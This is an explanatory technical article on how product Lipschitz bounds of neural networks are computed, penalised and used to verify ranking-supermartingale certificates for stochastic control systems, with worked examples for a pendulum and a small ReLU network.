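# Penalising a neural network's Lipschitz bound above a threshold when training verified certificates

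## Why a neural certificate needs a Lipschitz bound

A neural certificate is a neural network that assigns a number to every state of a controlled system. Proving certain properties of this network guarantees something about how the system behaves, for example that a vehicle always returns to a safe speed. Certificates matter most where the controller is also a neural network, because many successful simulations do not prove that such a controller works from every starting state. In *Stability Verification in Stochastic Control Systems via Neural Network Supermartingales* (2021), Lechner, Žikelić and colleagues trained such certificates for systems with random disturbances. A computer can check a certificate at only finitely many states, so the proof also needs a Lipschitz constant, which limits how fast the network's output can change between those states.

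During training, Lechner and colleagues add a penalty that is zero while an easily computed upper bound on the certificate's Lipschitz constant is at or below a set threshold, and grows with any excess above it. The idea of penalising such a bound comes from *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013), which computed the bound layer by layer for an image classifier and suggested that keeping it small might help networks generalise. Recent papers on verified control still cite this line of research, including *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems* (2025) and *Value Functions as Supermartingale Certificates* (2026).

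### The system and its policy

Time runs in steps. At each step the system is in a state x, which is a list of numbers. A policy π, here a neural network, chooses an action π(x). A random disturbance ω then arrives from a known probability distribution, and the dynamics function f gives the next state:

x' = f(x, π(x), ω)

One of the two test systems of Lechner and colleagues is a stochastic inverted pendulum, a rod that a motor has to balance upright. Its state consists of the angle θ from the upright position and the angular velocity v. The action is a torque u, clipped to lie between −1 and 1. With their parameter values put in, the equations come to

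v' = 0.9v + 0.75 sin θ + 8u + 0.002ω₁

θ' = θ + 0.05v' + 0.005ω₂

where ω₁ and ω₂ lie between −1 and 1, with values near 0 the most likely. The sine term is gravity, and it pushes the rod away from upright. Without torque or noise, a rod at rest at θ = 0.1 has a velocity of about 0.075 after one step and 0.145 after two. The policy has to supply the torque that reverses this.

The states under study satisfy |θ| + |v| ≤ 0.5, and the target set contains those with |θ| + |v| ≤ 0.2. The target is a region because the noise never stops and keeps the rod from settling at a single point. Lechner and colleagues assume that the target is closed under the dynamics, meaning that no disturbance can take the system out once it is inside. Under that assumption, proving that the system reaches the target also proves that it stays there. The certificate does not test the assumption, since its condition applies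 only outside the target.

### Ranking supermartingales

The certificate that Lechner and colleagues use is a ranking supermartingale. This is a continuous function V of the state that is never negative and that satisfies, for some fixed ε above 0 and every state x outside the target set,

average over ω of V(f(x, π(x), ω)) ≤ V(x) − ε.

This inequality is the expected decrease condition. A disturbance may raise V on a given step, as long as V falls by at least ε on average over all disturbances. Chakarov and Sankaranarayanan introduced ranking supermartingales in 2013 to prove that programs with random choices terminate. The stochastic Lyapunov function, an older tool for control systems, must equal exactly 0 throughout the target set, which is hard to achieve with a trained network. A ranking supermartingale does not have to equal 0 there, but it must decrease by at least a fixed amount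 on average.

*Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates* (Giacobbe, Henzinger and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example. A robot starts at distance 10 from its goal and stops once the distance is 1 or less. Each step takes it 0.01 closer with probability 3/4 and 0.01 further away with probability 1/4. If V(x) = x, where x is the distance, then V falls by 0.005 per step on average, so V is a ranking supermartingale with ε = 0.005.

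Such a function proves arrival by a budget argument. Let T be the number of steps until the system reaches the target, and hold V fixed from then on. Every step that begins outside the target takes at least ε off the average value of V. After i steps, the average is therefore at most V(x0) minus ε times the sum of the probabilities that the system was still outside at steps 0, 1, …, i − 1. Since V is never negative, that sum cannot exceed V(x0)/ε, however large i becomes. Two results follow:

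- The sum of these probabilities over all steps equals the expected value of T, so the expected time to reach the target is at most V(x0)/ε.
- A sum of infinitely many terms can stay finite only if the terms shrink to 0, so the probability of never arriving is 0. The system reaches the target with probability 1.

For the robot, the bound is 10/0.005 = 2,000 steps. The true average is 1,800, because the robot has 9 units to cover at 0.005 per step. The bound is higher because it allows for V falling from 10 to 0, but V is still 1 when the robot arrives.

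By the same argument, the probability that the system is still outside the target at step t is at most V(x0)/(εt). For the pendulum, Lechner and colleagues plot bounds on the expected time to reach the target, which range from 2 steps nearby to 18 further out. From a state with a bound of 18, the chance of needing 180 steps or more is at most 10%.

All of this holds for the system as modelled. Giacobbe and colleagues add a slope that makes their robot more likely to slip. If the slope raises the probability of a backward step from 1/4 to 3/4 at its steepest point, V rises there by 0.005 per step on average, so it is no longer a valid certificate. A related type of certificate, the reach-avoid certificate, also covers an unsafe set that the system must not enter, and it guarantees success with at least a stated probability.

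### Lipschitz constants, norms and the mesh

A number L is a Lipschitz constant of a function if the output never changes by more than L times the change in the input. The smallest such number is the exact constant. For the function 3x, the exact constant is 3, but 4 is also a Lipschitz constant. Badings, Koops and colleagues (2024) point out in *Policy Verification in Stochastic Dynamical Systems Using Logarithmic Neural Certificates* that computing the exact constant of a neural network is intractable, so verifiers use an upper bound. An upper bound is safe to use in a proof, although a loose one makes the proof harder to complete.

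With several inputs or outputs, the size of a change depends on the norm, the rule for turning a list of numbers into a single length. Four kinds of norm matter here:

- The 1-norm is the sum of the absolute values of the entries.
- The Euclidean norm is the square root of the sum of their squares.
- The ∞-norm is the largest absolute value.
- A weighted 1-norm multiplies each absolute value by a positive weight before adding.

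A function's Lipschitz constant depends on the norm used to measure its input. For the function x₁ + x₂, the exact constant is 1 in the 1-norm, about 1.41 in the Euclidean norm and 2 in the ∞-norm. A constant computed in one norm therefore has to be converted before it can be used in an argument that relies on another. Lechner and colleagues measure distances between states in the 1-norm, whereas Szegedy and colleagues used the Euclidean norm.

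The operator norm of a matrix is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector, for a given choice of vector norms. Multiplying the operator norms of a network's weight matrices gives the product bound, an easily computed upper limit on the network's Lipschitz constant. The threshold penalty acts on this bound.

The verifier checks the certificate on a finite grid of states. The mesh τ of the grid is the largest 1-norm distance from any state to the nearest grid point. Badings and colleagues use box-shaped cells that extend τ/d from the centre in each direction, where d is the number of state variables, so every state in a cell is within a 1-norm distance τ of the centre. For the pendulum, a mesh of 0.01 puts neighbouring points 0.01 apart. The region outside the target has an area of 0.42, so the grid needs about 4,200 points, or about 105,000 with a mesh of 0.002. The number of points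 grows exponentially with the number of state variables, which is the main limit on the method.

### From grid points to every state

The expected decrease condition has to hold at infinitely many states. For systems without noise, some methods pass the whole condition to an automatic solver, which either proves it or returns a state where it fails. *A Learner-Verifier Framework for Neural Network Controllers and Certificates of Stochastic Systems* (Chatterjee, Henzinger and colleagues, 2023) explains that this is difficult for systems with noise because the solver would need a formula for the average of a neural network's output over a probability distribution. It is not known whether such a formula exists in general. Random sampling gives only statistical estimates, so it does not help the proof either.

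At a single grid point, however, the verifier can compute a guaranteed upper limit on the average value of V over the possible next states. It divides the range of the noise into small cells and bounds the highest value of V in each cell with interval arithmetic, which passes ranges of numbers through the network instead of single numbers. It then combines these bounds into one limit. Lechner and colleagues tested this at 100 random pendulum states and found that the limit approached the average over 1,000 sampled next states as the cells became smaller.

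Lipschitz constants extend the result from the grid points to the states between them. Suppose a state x lies within distance τ of a grid point where the expected decrease in V is known. The decrease at x can be smaller for two reasons. First, V may already be lower at x than at the grid point, by an amount that V's Lipschitz constant limits. Second, the next value of V may be higher, because the system starts from a slightly different state and the policy π may choose a slightly different action. The Lipschitz constants of π, the dynamics f and V together limit this increase. The total loss is at most τK, where K is a factor built from the three constants. If the decrease at every grid point exceeds τK, V still decreases in expectation at every state outside the target.

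In the robot example there is no policy to account for, and both V and the dynamics have Lipschitz constant 1. Moving a distance τ away from a grid point can lower V at the present state by up to τ and raise it at the next state by up to τ, so the required margin is 2τ. The actual decrease is 0.005, so τ must be below 0.0025, and the stretch from 1 to 10 needs more than 1,800 grid points. Checking one point would be enough if we knew that the decrease is the same everywhere, but a proof that uses only the Lipschitz constants needs the rest.

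A loose upper bound on the Lipschitz constant of V increases the number of grid points needed. If the best available bound were 10 instead of 1, the margin would be 20τ, and proving the same fact for the robot would take more than 18,000 points. With two state variables, a grid ten times finer in each direction has a hundred times as many points. Chatterjee and colleagues say the penalty is meant to keep the bound low so that the certificate can be verified on a coarser grid.

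The Lipschitz constant of V also affects a sharper time bound in the same paper by Lechner and colleagues, under which the probability of a late arrival falls exponentially with t. The theorem assumes that the state moves at most a distance c in one step. Its proof then uses c as the limit on the change in V per step, which is correct only if V has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1. Otherwise, the limit should be c times that constant. The two simpler results, V(x0)/ε and V(x0)/(εt), do not depend on the Lipschitz constant.

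### One pass through the loop

A low training loss does not prove that a certificate is valid, so Lechner and colleagues alternate between two programs, a learner and a verifier. Earlier researchers developed this scheme for systems without noise. In the basic version, the policy is fixed and a run goes as follows.

1. The program lays a grid with mesh τ over the states outside the target. For each grid point it draws a number of random next states, 20 in the reported experiments.
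2. The learner trains a candidate V. Its loss grows wherever the average of V over the sampled next states is not far enough below V at the grid point, and the threshold penalty is a second term in the same loss.
3. The verifier computes the product bound of the trained V and from it the required margin.
4. The verifier checks every grid point, using the guaranteed upper limit on the average in place of the samples.
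5. If every point passes, the program reports that the target set is stable. If some points fail, it draws further next states for them and the learner trains again.

Inaccurate samples in the second step do not affect the final guarantee, because the verifier does not use them. Negative values of V do not affect it either. V is continuous on a closed and bounded set of states, so it has a minimum, and adding a large enough constant makes it nonnegative everywhere without changing how much it decreases.

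On the pendulum, the first candidate violated the expected decrease condition and the second passed. Chatterjee and colleagues note that a later candidate is not always better than an earlier one, because gradient descent on a neural network does not always find the best solution. If the loop runs out of time, the program returns "Unknown". This can mean that the policy is unstable, that the learner has failed to find a good V, or that a sound V has too large a product bound to pass on the grid in use.

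## Computing the bound from the weights

The verifier can compute the product bound from a trained network's weight matrices alone. Lechner and colleagues do this for the certificate V, and also for the policy π when it is a neural network. A follow-up paper, *Learning Provably Stabilizing Neural Controllers for Discrete-Time Stochastic Systems* (Ansaripour, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2022), trains the two networks together and recomputes both bounds in every round of the loop. Both papers take the method from a short section of the 2013 paper by Szegedy and colleagues.

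### One layer at a time

A feedforward network applies its layers in sequence. Each layer multiplies its input by a weight matrix W, adds a bias vector b, and applies an activation function to every entry of the result. The most common activation, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with 0 and leaves the others unchanged. Suppose two inputs to a ReLU layer, x and x + r, differ by the vector r. Three steps give an upper limit on the distance between their outputs.

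1. The bias cancels. Before the activation, the two results are W(x + r) + b and Wx + b, and their difference is Wr.
2. ReLU never moves two numbers further apart. If both are positive, their difference stays the same. If both are negative, it becomes 0, and if they have opposite signs, it shrinks. This holds for every entry, so the 1-norm, the Euclidean norm and the ∞-norm of the difference cannot grow.
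3. The length of Wr is at most the operator norm ‖W‖ times the length of r.

A ReLU layer therefore has the Lipschitz constant ‖W‖, whatever its biases are.

Lipschitz constants multiply when one function feeds into another. If the first layer at most triples a distance and the second at most doubles it, the two together increase it by at most a factor of 6. For a network with weight matrices W₁, …, W_k this gives

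L ≤ ‖W_k‖ · … · ‖W₂‖ · ‖W₁‖,

which is the product bound. It is usually larger than the exact constant, because the direction that one layer stretches most is rarely the direction that the next layer stretches most. Pintore and Després (2024), in *Computable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks*, compare it with several tighter bounds and label it the "worst bound". They also point out that the inequality needs only the rule that the norm of a matrix product is at most the product of the norms. It therefore holds in the 1-norm and the ∞-norm as well as in the Euclidean norm.

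Other activations need their own factor in the product. For a function that acts on each entry separately, the factor is its steepest slope. Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, list the values for common choices. The factor is 1 for ReLU, tanh and softplus, a smooth version of ReLU, so they leave the bound unchanged. Ansaripour and colleagues apply softplus to the output of V to keep it nonnegative, which does not change the bound. The factor for sigmoid is 1/4, which would lower the bound. Clipping an action to lie between −1 and 1, as in the pendulum, has a factor of 1.

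Some networks add a layer's input back to its output, giving x + φ(x). The Lipschitz bounds of functions add when the functions are added, so such a block has the bound 1 + L, where L is the bound for φ. Luo and colleagues extend this to networks with arbitrary branches by multiplying the bounds along each path from input to output and adding the results. The number of paths can make this bound very large. For example, ten blocks in a row, each with L = 1, give 2¹⁰ = 1,024.

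### Pooling, normalisation and convolutions

Szegedy and colleagues studied image classifiers, which contain layers that certificate networks usually lack. One is the max-pooling layer, which divides an image into windows and keeps only the largest value in each. They argue that it cannot increase distances, because it copies some of its inputs and drops the rest. This holds when the windows do not overlap, but overlapping windows can copy the same input more than once. In a 3 × 3 image with four overlapping 2 × 2 windows, the centre pixel belongs to all four. If it is the largest value, raising it by 1 raises all four outputs by 1, which changes the output by 2 in Euclidean distance and by 4 in the 1-norm. Only the ∞-norm distance is guaranteed not to increase when windows overlap.

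A contrast-normalisation layer scales down strong signals. In the paper's form it computes

φ(x) = x / (ε + ‖x‖²)^γ,

with a small constant ε above 0 and an exponent γ between 0.5 and 1. Its Euclidean Lipschitz constant is ε^(−γ). The function is steepest at x = 0, where it simply divides by ε^γ, and it flattens out as the signal grows. With ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.5 the constant is 10, so this layer can raise the product considerably even though its purpose is to shrink large inputs.

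A convolutional layer slides a small grid of weights, the kernel, across an image. This operation is linear, so a matrix can represent it, with the kernel's weights repeated across the rows. For a colour image of 224 × 224 pixels, that matrix has 150,528 columns. Szegedy and colleagues avoid building it by using the Fourier transform, which splits an image into waves of different frequencies. The transform preserves Euclidean length up to a fixed factor and turns the convolution into a separate, much smaller matrix multiplication at each frequency. Each small matrix has one row per output channel and one column per input channel. The layer's operator norm is the largest singular value among these small matrices.

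If the kernel moves Δ pixels at a time (a stride of Δ), groups of Δ² frequencies become indistinguishable in the output, and the small matrix needs Δ² times as many columns. The printed formula scales this matrix by 1/Δ², which is too small a factor for strides above 1. For example, a kernel with a single weight of 1 keeps every Δ-th pixel in each direction and discards the others. An image with one bright pixel has the same norm afterwards if that pixel is kept, so the operator norm is 1. The printed formula gives 1/Δ, but scaling the matrix by 1/Δ instead of 1/Δ² gives the correct value.

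The 1-norm bound requires no Fourier transform. Each input channel's total is the sum of the absolute values of all kernel weights that act on it, across all output channels. The largest total is an upper bound on the operator norm for any stride.

### The bounds for AlexNet

Szegedy and colleagues applied their method to AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier with five convolutional and three fully connected layers. The last column below shows the product of their layer bounds.

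| Layer | Size of the weights | Stride | Bound | Product so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolution 1 | 3 × 11 × 11 × 96 | 4 | 2.75 | 2.75 |
| Convolution 2 | 96 × 5 × 5 × 256 | 1 | 10 | 27.5 |
| Convolution 3 | 256 × 3 × 3 × 384 | 1 | 7 | 192.5 |
| Convolution 4 | 384 × 3 × 3 × 384 | 1 | 7.5 | 1,444 |
| Convolution 5 | 384 × 3 × 3 × 256 | 1 | 11 | 15,881 |
| Fully connected 1 | 9216 × 4096 | – | 3.12 | 49,550 |
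| Fully connected 2 | 4096 × 4096 | – | 4 | 198,198 |
| Fully connected 3 | 4096 × 1000 | – | 4 | 792,792 |

No single layer has a bound above 11, but the product is about 790,000. This figure is only an order-of-magnitude estimate. If the first entry comes from the formula as printed, its correct value is 11 instead of 2.75, and the product rises to about 3.2 million. AlexNet also pools over overlapping windows, which could multiply the bound by up to 2 for each of its three pooling layers. The table also leaves out the normalisation layers.

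Szegedy and colleagues calculated the bound to study adversarial examples, which are images with tiny changes that make a classifier fail. They note that a small bound guarantees that no such examples exist, but a large bound does not prove that they do. They propose penalising each layer's bound separately but report no experiment with this penalty. Lechner and colleagues instead penalise the product of the layer bounds for the whole network.

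### Matching the norm to the mesh

Szegedy and colleagues use the Euclidean norm, for which the operator norm of a weight matrix W is its largest singular value, the square root of the largest eigenvalue of WᵀW. The mesh of the verifier's grid, however, is a 1-norm distance, so the matching operator norm is the largest sum of absolute values in any column of W.

This rule follows because Wr is the sum of the columns of W, each multiplied by the corresponding entry of r. The 1-norm of Wr is therefore at most the sum of the columns' 1-norms, each multiplied by the absolute value of the corresponding entry of r. That sum is at most the largest column 1-norm times the 1-norm of r. A vector r that changes only the input belonging to the largest column reaches this limit.

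In the ∞-norm, the corresponding quantity is the largest absolute row sum. Each row produces one output, which changes most when every input changes by the same magnitude and each change has the same sign as its weight in the row.

Column sums and row sums are also simpler to compute than singular values. The certificate network of Lechner and colleagues has two inputs, one hidden layer of 128 units and one output, so its weight matrices have 256 and 128 entries. Computing the column-sum bound takes only 384 absolute values, two sums, 128 comparisons and one multiplication.

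### A worked example

Take a small network with two inputs, two hidden ReLU units and one output:

h₁ = max(0, 2x₁ − x₂)

h₂ = max(0, x₁ + 3x₂)

V(x) = h₁ − 2h₂

Its first weight matrix W₁ has the rows (2, −1) and (1, 3), and its second, W₂, is the single row (1, −2).

The column sums of W₁ are 2 + 1 = 3 and 1 + 3 = 4, so its norm is 4. W₂ has one entry in each column, so its norm is the largest absolute entry, 2, and the product bound is 8. With row sums, the norm of W₁ is again 4, but the norm of W₂ is 1 + 2 = 3, so the product is 12. With singular values, the norm of W₁ is the square root of the largest eigenvalue of W₁ᵀW₁. This matrix has rows (5, 1) and (1, 10), and its largest eigenvalue is about 10.19, so the norm of W₁ is about 3.19. The norm of W₂ is √5 ≈ 2.24, and the product is about 7.14.

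This network is small enough to find the exact constants as well. Each hidden unit is either on or off, so there are four cases, and in each of them V is a linear function:

- With both units on, V = (2x₁ − x₂) − 2(x₁ + 3x₂) = −7x₂.
- With only the first on, V = 2x₁ − x₂.
- With only the second on, V = −2x₁ − 6x₂.
- With both off, V = 0.

In the 1-norm, V changes fastest when only the input with the largest coefficient moves, so the exact constant is 7. For example, V is −7 at the state (1, 1) and −7.7 at (1, 1.1), a change of 0.7 over a distance of 0.1. In the ∞-norm, both inputs can move the full distance at once, so the third case gives 2 + 6 = 8.

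| Norm | ‖W₁‖ | ‖W₂‖ | Product bound | Exact constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1-norm (column sums) | 4 | 2 | 8 | 7 |
| Euclidean (singular values) | 3.19 | 2.24 | 7.14 | 7 |
| ∞-norm (row sums) | 4 | 3 | 12 | 8 |

All three products are valid for a grid with a 1-norm mesh. V has a single output, so the size of a change in V is its absolute value, whichever norm applies to the input. A vector's 1-norm is never smaller than its Euclidean norm or ∞-norm, so if V changes by at most 7.14 times the Euclidean distance between two states, it also changes by at most 7.14 times their 1-norm distance. The verifier can therefore compute all three and use the smallest, which here is 7.14, about 11% below the column-sum bound of 8.

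The comparison has to be between whole products, because choosing the smaller norm separately for each layer can give an invalid bound. Suppose a network copies a single input into two hidden units and then adds them. Its first matrix is a column of two ones, with a maximum row sum of 1, and its second is a row of two ones, with a maximum column sum of 1. Multiplying these two norms gives 1, although the output is 2x for every positive x. Using any one of the three norms for both layers gives the correct value of 2.

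Which norm gives the smallest product depends on the weights. The singular-value product can never be the largest of the three, because the largest singular value of any matrix is at most the square root of its largest column sum times its largest row sum. Beyond that, the shape of the network matters a great deal. As a rough illustration, take the network sizes that Lechner and colleagues used and fill every weight matrix with random entries of +1 and −1:

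| Network | Column sums | Singular values | Row sums |
|---|---|---|---|
| V, with one hidden layer of 128 units | 128 | about 130 | 256 |
| π, with two hidden layers of 128 units | 16,384 | about 3,000 | 32,768 |

For V, column sums and singular values give nearly the same bound. For a policy with one output, such as the pendulum's torque, the singular-value bound is about five times lower. The difference comes from the 128 × 128 matrix between the two hidden layers. The absolute values in each of its columns sum to 128, but its largest singular value is only about 23, because random signs mostly cancel in any one direction. Training changes the weights, so these ratios will not carry over exactly, but the singular-value bound takes little effort to compute and may be tighter for a policy with several hidden layers.

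### Policies with several outputs

A policy often outputs several actions at once, and then the norm matters for the output too. The argument that extends the check from grid points to all states uses the 1-norm to measure changes in the action, so a bound computed in another norm may be too small.

The policy π(x) = (x, x) copies a single state variable into two actions. If x changes by 0.1, both actions change by 0.1, and the 1-norm of the change is 0.2. The exact Lipschitz constant in the 1-norm is therefore 2, which is also the column sum. The largest singular value (√2 ≈ 1.41) and the row sum (1) are both smaller than 2, so neither is a valid constant in the 1-norm as it stands.

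For a vector with m entries, the 1-norm is at most √m times the Euclidean norm and at most m times the ∞-norm. To correct the bounds for a policy with m outputs, the singular-value product must therefore be multiplied by √m and the row-sum product by m. In the example, both corrected products are exactly 2. Column sums need no correction because they use the 1-norm throughout. The verifier can again take the smallest of the three products once the corrections are made. With four outputs and random weights as above, singular values still give the lowest bound, roughly 7,000 after doubling, compared with 65,536 for column sums.

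### Errors that make the bound too small

A product bound that is too small can let the verifier approve a certificate that does not hold, whereas one that is too large only adds work. Some published constants have been too large. Luo and colleagues correct two earlier papers that gave a value of 1 for softmax and for sigmoid, whose true Lipschitz constants are 1/2 and 1/4. The following errors make the bound too small.

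The first is summing along the wrong axis. The PyTorch library stores a weight matrix with one row per output and one column per input, as in the notation here, but Keras and Flax store the transpose. Summing absolute values down the first axis and taking the maximum therefore gives the column sum in PyTorch but the row sum in the other two. For a certificate with one output, the row-sum product is still a valid bound, although often a larger one. For a policy with several outputs, the result can be too small by a factor of up to m, and testing the code only on V will not reveal the error. The two-action policy π(x) = (x, x) is a quick test, since correct code must return 2 for it. Singular values avoid this problem because they are the same for a matrix and its transpose.

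Stopping power iteration too early is another source of error. Power iteration is a standard way to approximate the largest singular value of a large matrix. It starts from a random vector, multiplies it alternately by Wᵀ and W, and rescales it to length 1 each time. The vector gradually turns towards the direction that W stretches most, and the estimate is the factor by which W stretches the current vector. W cannot stretch any vector by more than the operator norm, so the estimate approaches the true value from below. According to Luo and colleagues, the error shrinks with each step in proportion to the ratio of the second-largest singular value to the largest.

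For W₁ in the worked example, that ratio is about 0.69. Starting from the vector (1, 0), one step gives an estimate of 2.28 and four steps give 3.09, while the true norm is 3.19. Multiplying these estimates by √5 for the second layer gives supposed bounds of 5.10 and 6.90, both below the exact constant of 7. Power iteration is still useful during training because it is fast and gradients can pass through it. For the final check, a full singular value decomposition is practical for matrices with a few hundred rows. The Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of all squared entries, takes less computation and is never below the largest singular value. For W₁ it is √15 ≈ 3.87.

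Some activations have slopes greater than 1. Luo and colleagues give Lipschitz constants of about 1.13 for GELU and about 1.1 for Swish, two smooth alternatives to ReLU. In a policy with two hidden GELU layers, the product of the matrix norms needs an extra factor of 1.13² ≈ 1.28. Code written for ReLU networks will silently omit this factor if someone later changes the activation. It can also miss any rescaling of the state before it enters the network. Dividing the inputs by 0.1, for example, multiplies the Lipschitz constant by 10.

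Rounding error is much smaller, but a proof has to account for it. In 32-bit arithmetic, each operation can introduce a relative error of about 6 × 10⁻⁸, so a sum of 128 absolute values can be too low by nearly one part in 100,000. For the networks of Lechner and colleagues, multiplying the final column-sum bound by 1.0001 more than compensates for this error. Rounding upwards at every step is more rigorous.

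Sampling can help catch all of these mistakes. The slope of the network at any single state is a lower limit on its exact constant, so a computed bound that falls below a sampled slope must be wrong. Luo and colleagues ran a similar test on their activation constants, using gradient-based optimisation to search for the steepest slope. In the worked example, almost any sample of states would include one with slope 7 and so expose the false bound of 6.90. The largest sampled slope cannot replace the bound, because a steeper state may lie between the samples. CLEVER, a method that Luo and colleagues describe, has the same limitation. It samples slopes near a given input and fits a statistical distribution to extrapolate to their maximum, so its result is an estimate and cannot support a proof.

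### Networks without a global constant

The method assumes that every layer has a finite Lipschitz constant, but some layers have none that holds for all inputs. For example, the slope of x² is 2x, which grows without limit. On a bounded set, x² does have a finite constant, such as 1 for |x| ≤ 0.5. A certificate that squares its last hidden layer therefore needs a limit on the values it squares, and this limit must hold for next states as well as current ones.

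Standard dot-product attention, the central layer of large language models, has the same difficulty. It computes products between the vectors in a sequence to determine how much each one influences the others. Luo and colleagues cite a 2021 proof by Kim and colleagues that the layer has no global Lipschitz constant, and they collect several bounds that hold within a ball of given radius. For a sequence of 10 vectors and weight matrices of norm 1, a bound by Hu and colleagues gives 220 at radius 1 and 880 at radius 2. A tighter one by Castin and colleagues gives at most about 12 and 45. Bounds of this kind could in principle work for a policy with attention layers, because the states under study form a bounded set. The designer would have to bound the inputs to each attention layer and recompute those limits whenever training changed the layers before it.

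## From the bound to the required margin

The product bounds on the certificate V and the policy π enter the proof through a single number. The verifier combines them with a Lipschitz constant of the dynamics f, which the user supplies, into

K = L_V (L_f (L_π + 1) + 1).

Here L_V, L_π and L_f are the constants of V, π and f, all in the 1-norm. At every grid point x̃ the verifier then requires

average over ω of V(f(x̃, π(x̃), ω)) < V(x̃) − τK,

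where τ is the mesh. V therefore has to fall on average by more than τK, the required margin. Lechner and colleagues prove in their Theorem 3 that this is enough: if every grid point passes, V falls on average by at least some fixed ε above 0 at every state outside the target set.

### The proof in five steps

Let x be any state outside the target set, and let x̃ be a grid point within distance τ of x. The noise ω has the same fixed value at both points.

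1. The states differ by at most τ, so the policy's actions differ by at most L_π τ. In the 1-norm these two differences add up, and the input to f changes by at most (L_π + 1)τ.
2. The next states differ by at most L_f (L_π + 1)τ.
3. The values of V at the next states differ by at most L_V L_f (L_π + 1)τ.
4. This limit is the same for every ω, so it also holds for the average over ω.
5. The present value V(x) is lower than V(x̃) by at most L_V τ.

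The decrease at a state is the present value of V minus the average next value. Compared with x̃, the present value can be lower by at most L_V τ and the average next value can be higher by at most L_V L_f (L_π + 1)τ, so the decrease can be smaller by at most their sum, τK.

The 1 next to L_π is there because the state affects f directly as well as through the policy. The last 1 accounts for the value of V at the current state. In short, the decrease, as a function of the state, has the Lipschitz constant K.

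The fifth step of the printed proof has a sign error, where the lower limit on V(x) adds L_V times the distance instead of subtracting it. The next line uses the correct value, so the theorem still holds. Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues (2022) use the same K for reach-avoid certificates in *Learning Control Policies for Stochastic Systems with Reach-avoid Guarantees* and print the step correctly.

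### Why both points can share the same noise

The noise has the same probability distribution wherever the system is. The averages at x and x̃ therefore run over the same values of ω with the same probabilities, so their difference equals the average of the differences at each ω. The proof does not claim that two real runs would meet the same disturbance. Badings and colleagues make this explicit by defining L_f for a fixed ω and taking the average only at the end.

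If the proof compared independent draws of the noise, the next states could differ by the full range of the noise even from identical starting points. That difference would not shrink as the mesh got finer, so no grid would be fine enough.

The size of the disturbance may still depend on the state, as long as the dependence in f is smooth. For x' = 0.9x + 0.1xω with ω between −1 and 1, 1 is a Lipschitz constant for every ω. A probability that varies with the state is harder to handle, such as a robot's probability of stepping backwards when it depends on position. A model can draw ω uniformly between 0 and 1 and move the robot backwards whenever ω is below that probability. For a fixed ω, the next state then jumps where the probability equals ω, so f has no Lipschitz constant and the proof does not apply.

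### A worked margin

Besides the pendulum, Lechner and colleagues tested a system that is linear apart from a limit on the action. It has two state variables and one action u:

x₁' = x₁ + 0.045x₂ + 0.45g(u) + 0.015ω₁

x₂' = 0.9x₂ + 0.5g(u) + 0.005ω₂

The function g clips the action between −1 and 1, and each ω has a triangular distribution on the same range. The states under study and the target set are the same as for the pendulum.

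The absolute values of each input's coefficients in the two equations add up to 1 for x₁, 0.945 for x₂ and 0.95 for u. Clipping does not increase differences and the noise is fixed, so L_f is the largest of these sums, 1.

With illustrative values of L_π = 4 and L_V = 5, and the published run's mesh of 0.002, the largest possible changes are as follows.

| Quantity | Calculation | Largest change |
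|---|---|---|
| State | τ | 0.002 |
| Action | 4 × 0.002 | 0.008 |
| State and action together | 0.002 + 0.008 | 0.010 |
| Next state | 1 × 0.010 | 0.010 |
| V at the next state | 5 × 0.010 | 0.050 |
| V at the present state | 5 × 0.002 | 0.010 |
| Decrease in V | 0.050 + 0.010 | 0.060 |

This agrees with the formula, which gives K = 5 × (1 × 5 + 1) = 30 and a required margin of 30 × 0.002 = 0.06. Most of the margin comes from the next state, and most of the next state's share comes from the policy.

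V cannot fall by more than L_V times the distance the system moves, so the margin also sets a minimum speed. This limit and the margin are both proportional to L_V, so the minimum speed does not depend on L_V. In the example, the average distance moved in one step has to exceed 0.002 × 6 = 0.012 at every grid point. If the policy moves the system more slowly than that anywhere outside the target, no certificate can pass on this grid, whatever its Lipschitz constant.

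Lechner and colleagues assume that the system never leaves the set of states under study, and never leaves the target once inside it. Both assumptions fail with the numbers printed for this system. At the state (0.2, 0), on the edge of the target, an action of −a leads without noise to (0.2 − 0.45a, −0.5a). The 1-norm of that state is 0.2 + 0.05a for a up to 0.44, and larger for greater a. A positive action also increases the norm. No policy can therefore move the state inwards from this point in one step, and the noise can push it out. The same is true at (0.5, 0) on the outer edge. An implementation could clip the state to keep it inside the outer set, but the clipping would then be part of f, and L_f would have to account for it.

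### From K to the time bound

The proof also gives ε as the smallest decrease at any grid point, minus τK. The expected time to reach the target from the starting state x0 is at most V(x0)/ε, so a smaller K lowers this bound and also makes the check easier to pass.

Suppose the smallest decrease on the grid is 0.08. With the required margin of 0.06, ε is 0.02, and the expected time from a state where V = 1 is at most 50 steps. If K were 15 instead of 30 and the decrease stayed the same, the margin would be 0.03, ε would be 0.05, and the bound on the expected time would fall to 20 steps. The exponential bound on late arrivals would also improve, because its rate grows roughly with ε² when ε is small. Here the rate would rise by a factor of up to about 6.

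Two details matter when calculating these bounds:

- If V needs an added constant to become nonnegative, the smallest sufficient one gives the best bound, because the constant also raises V(x0).
- Rescaling V achieves nothing. Dividing V by 10 divides L_V, K, the decrease, ε and V(x0) by 10 as well, so the same grid points pass and the time bound stays the same.

K must therefore become smaller relative to the decrease. This can happen if the network has less slope that does not contribute to the decrease, or if its weights give a product bound closer to the exact Lipschitz constant.

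A finer mesh has the same effect on ε as a smaller K. Once a certificate has passed, the user can check it again with half the mesh spacing and obtain a better time bound without further training. In two dimensions this takes four times as many grid points.

### Bounding the average at a grid point

The check compares the average next value of V with V(x̃) − τK, but the verifier has only an upper limit on that average. The more this limit exceeds the true average, the less of the decrease in V is left for the margin. At a fixed grid point the action is also fixed, so only the noise varies. The calculation has four steps.

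1. Divide the range of the noise into cells.
2. For each cell, find a box that contains every next state the noise in that cell can produce.
3. Pass the box through V with interval arithmetic, which gives an upper limit on V over the whole box.
4. Multiply each upper limit by the probability that the noise falls in that cell, and add up the results.

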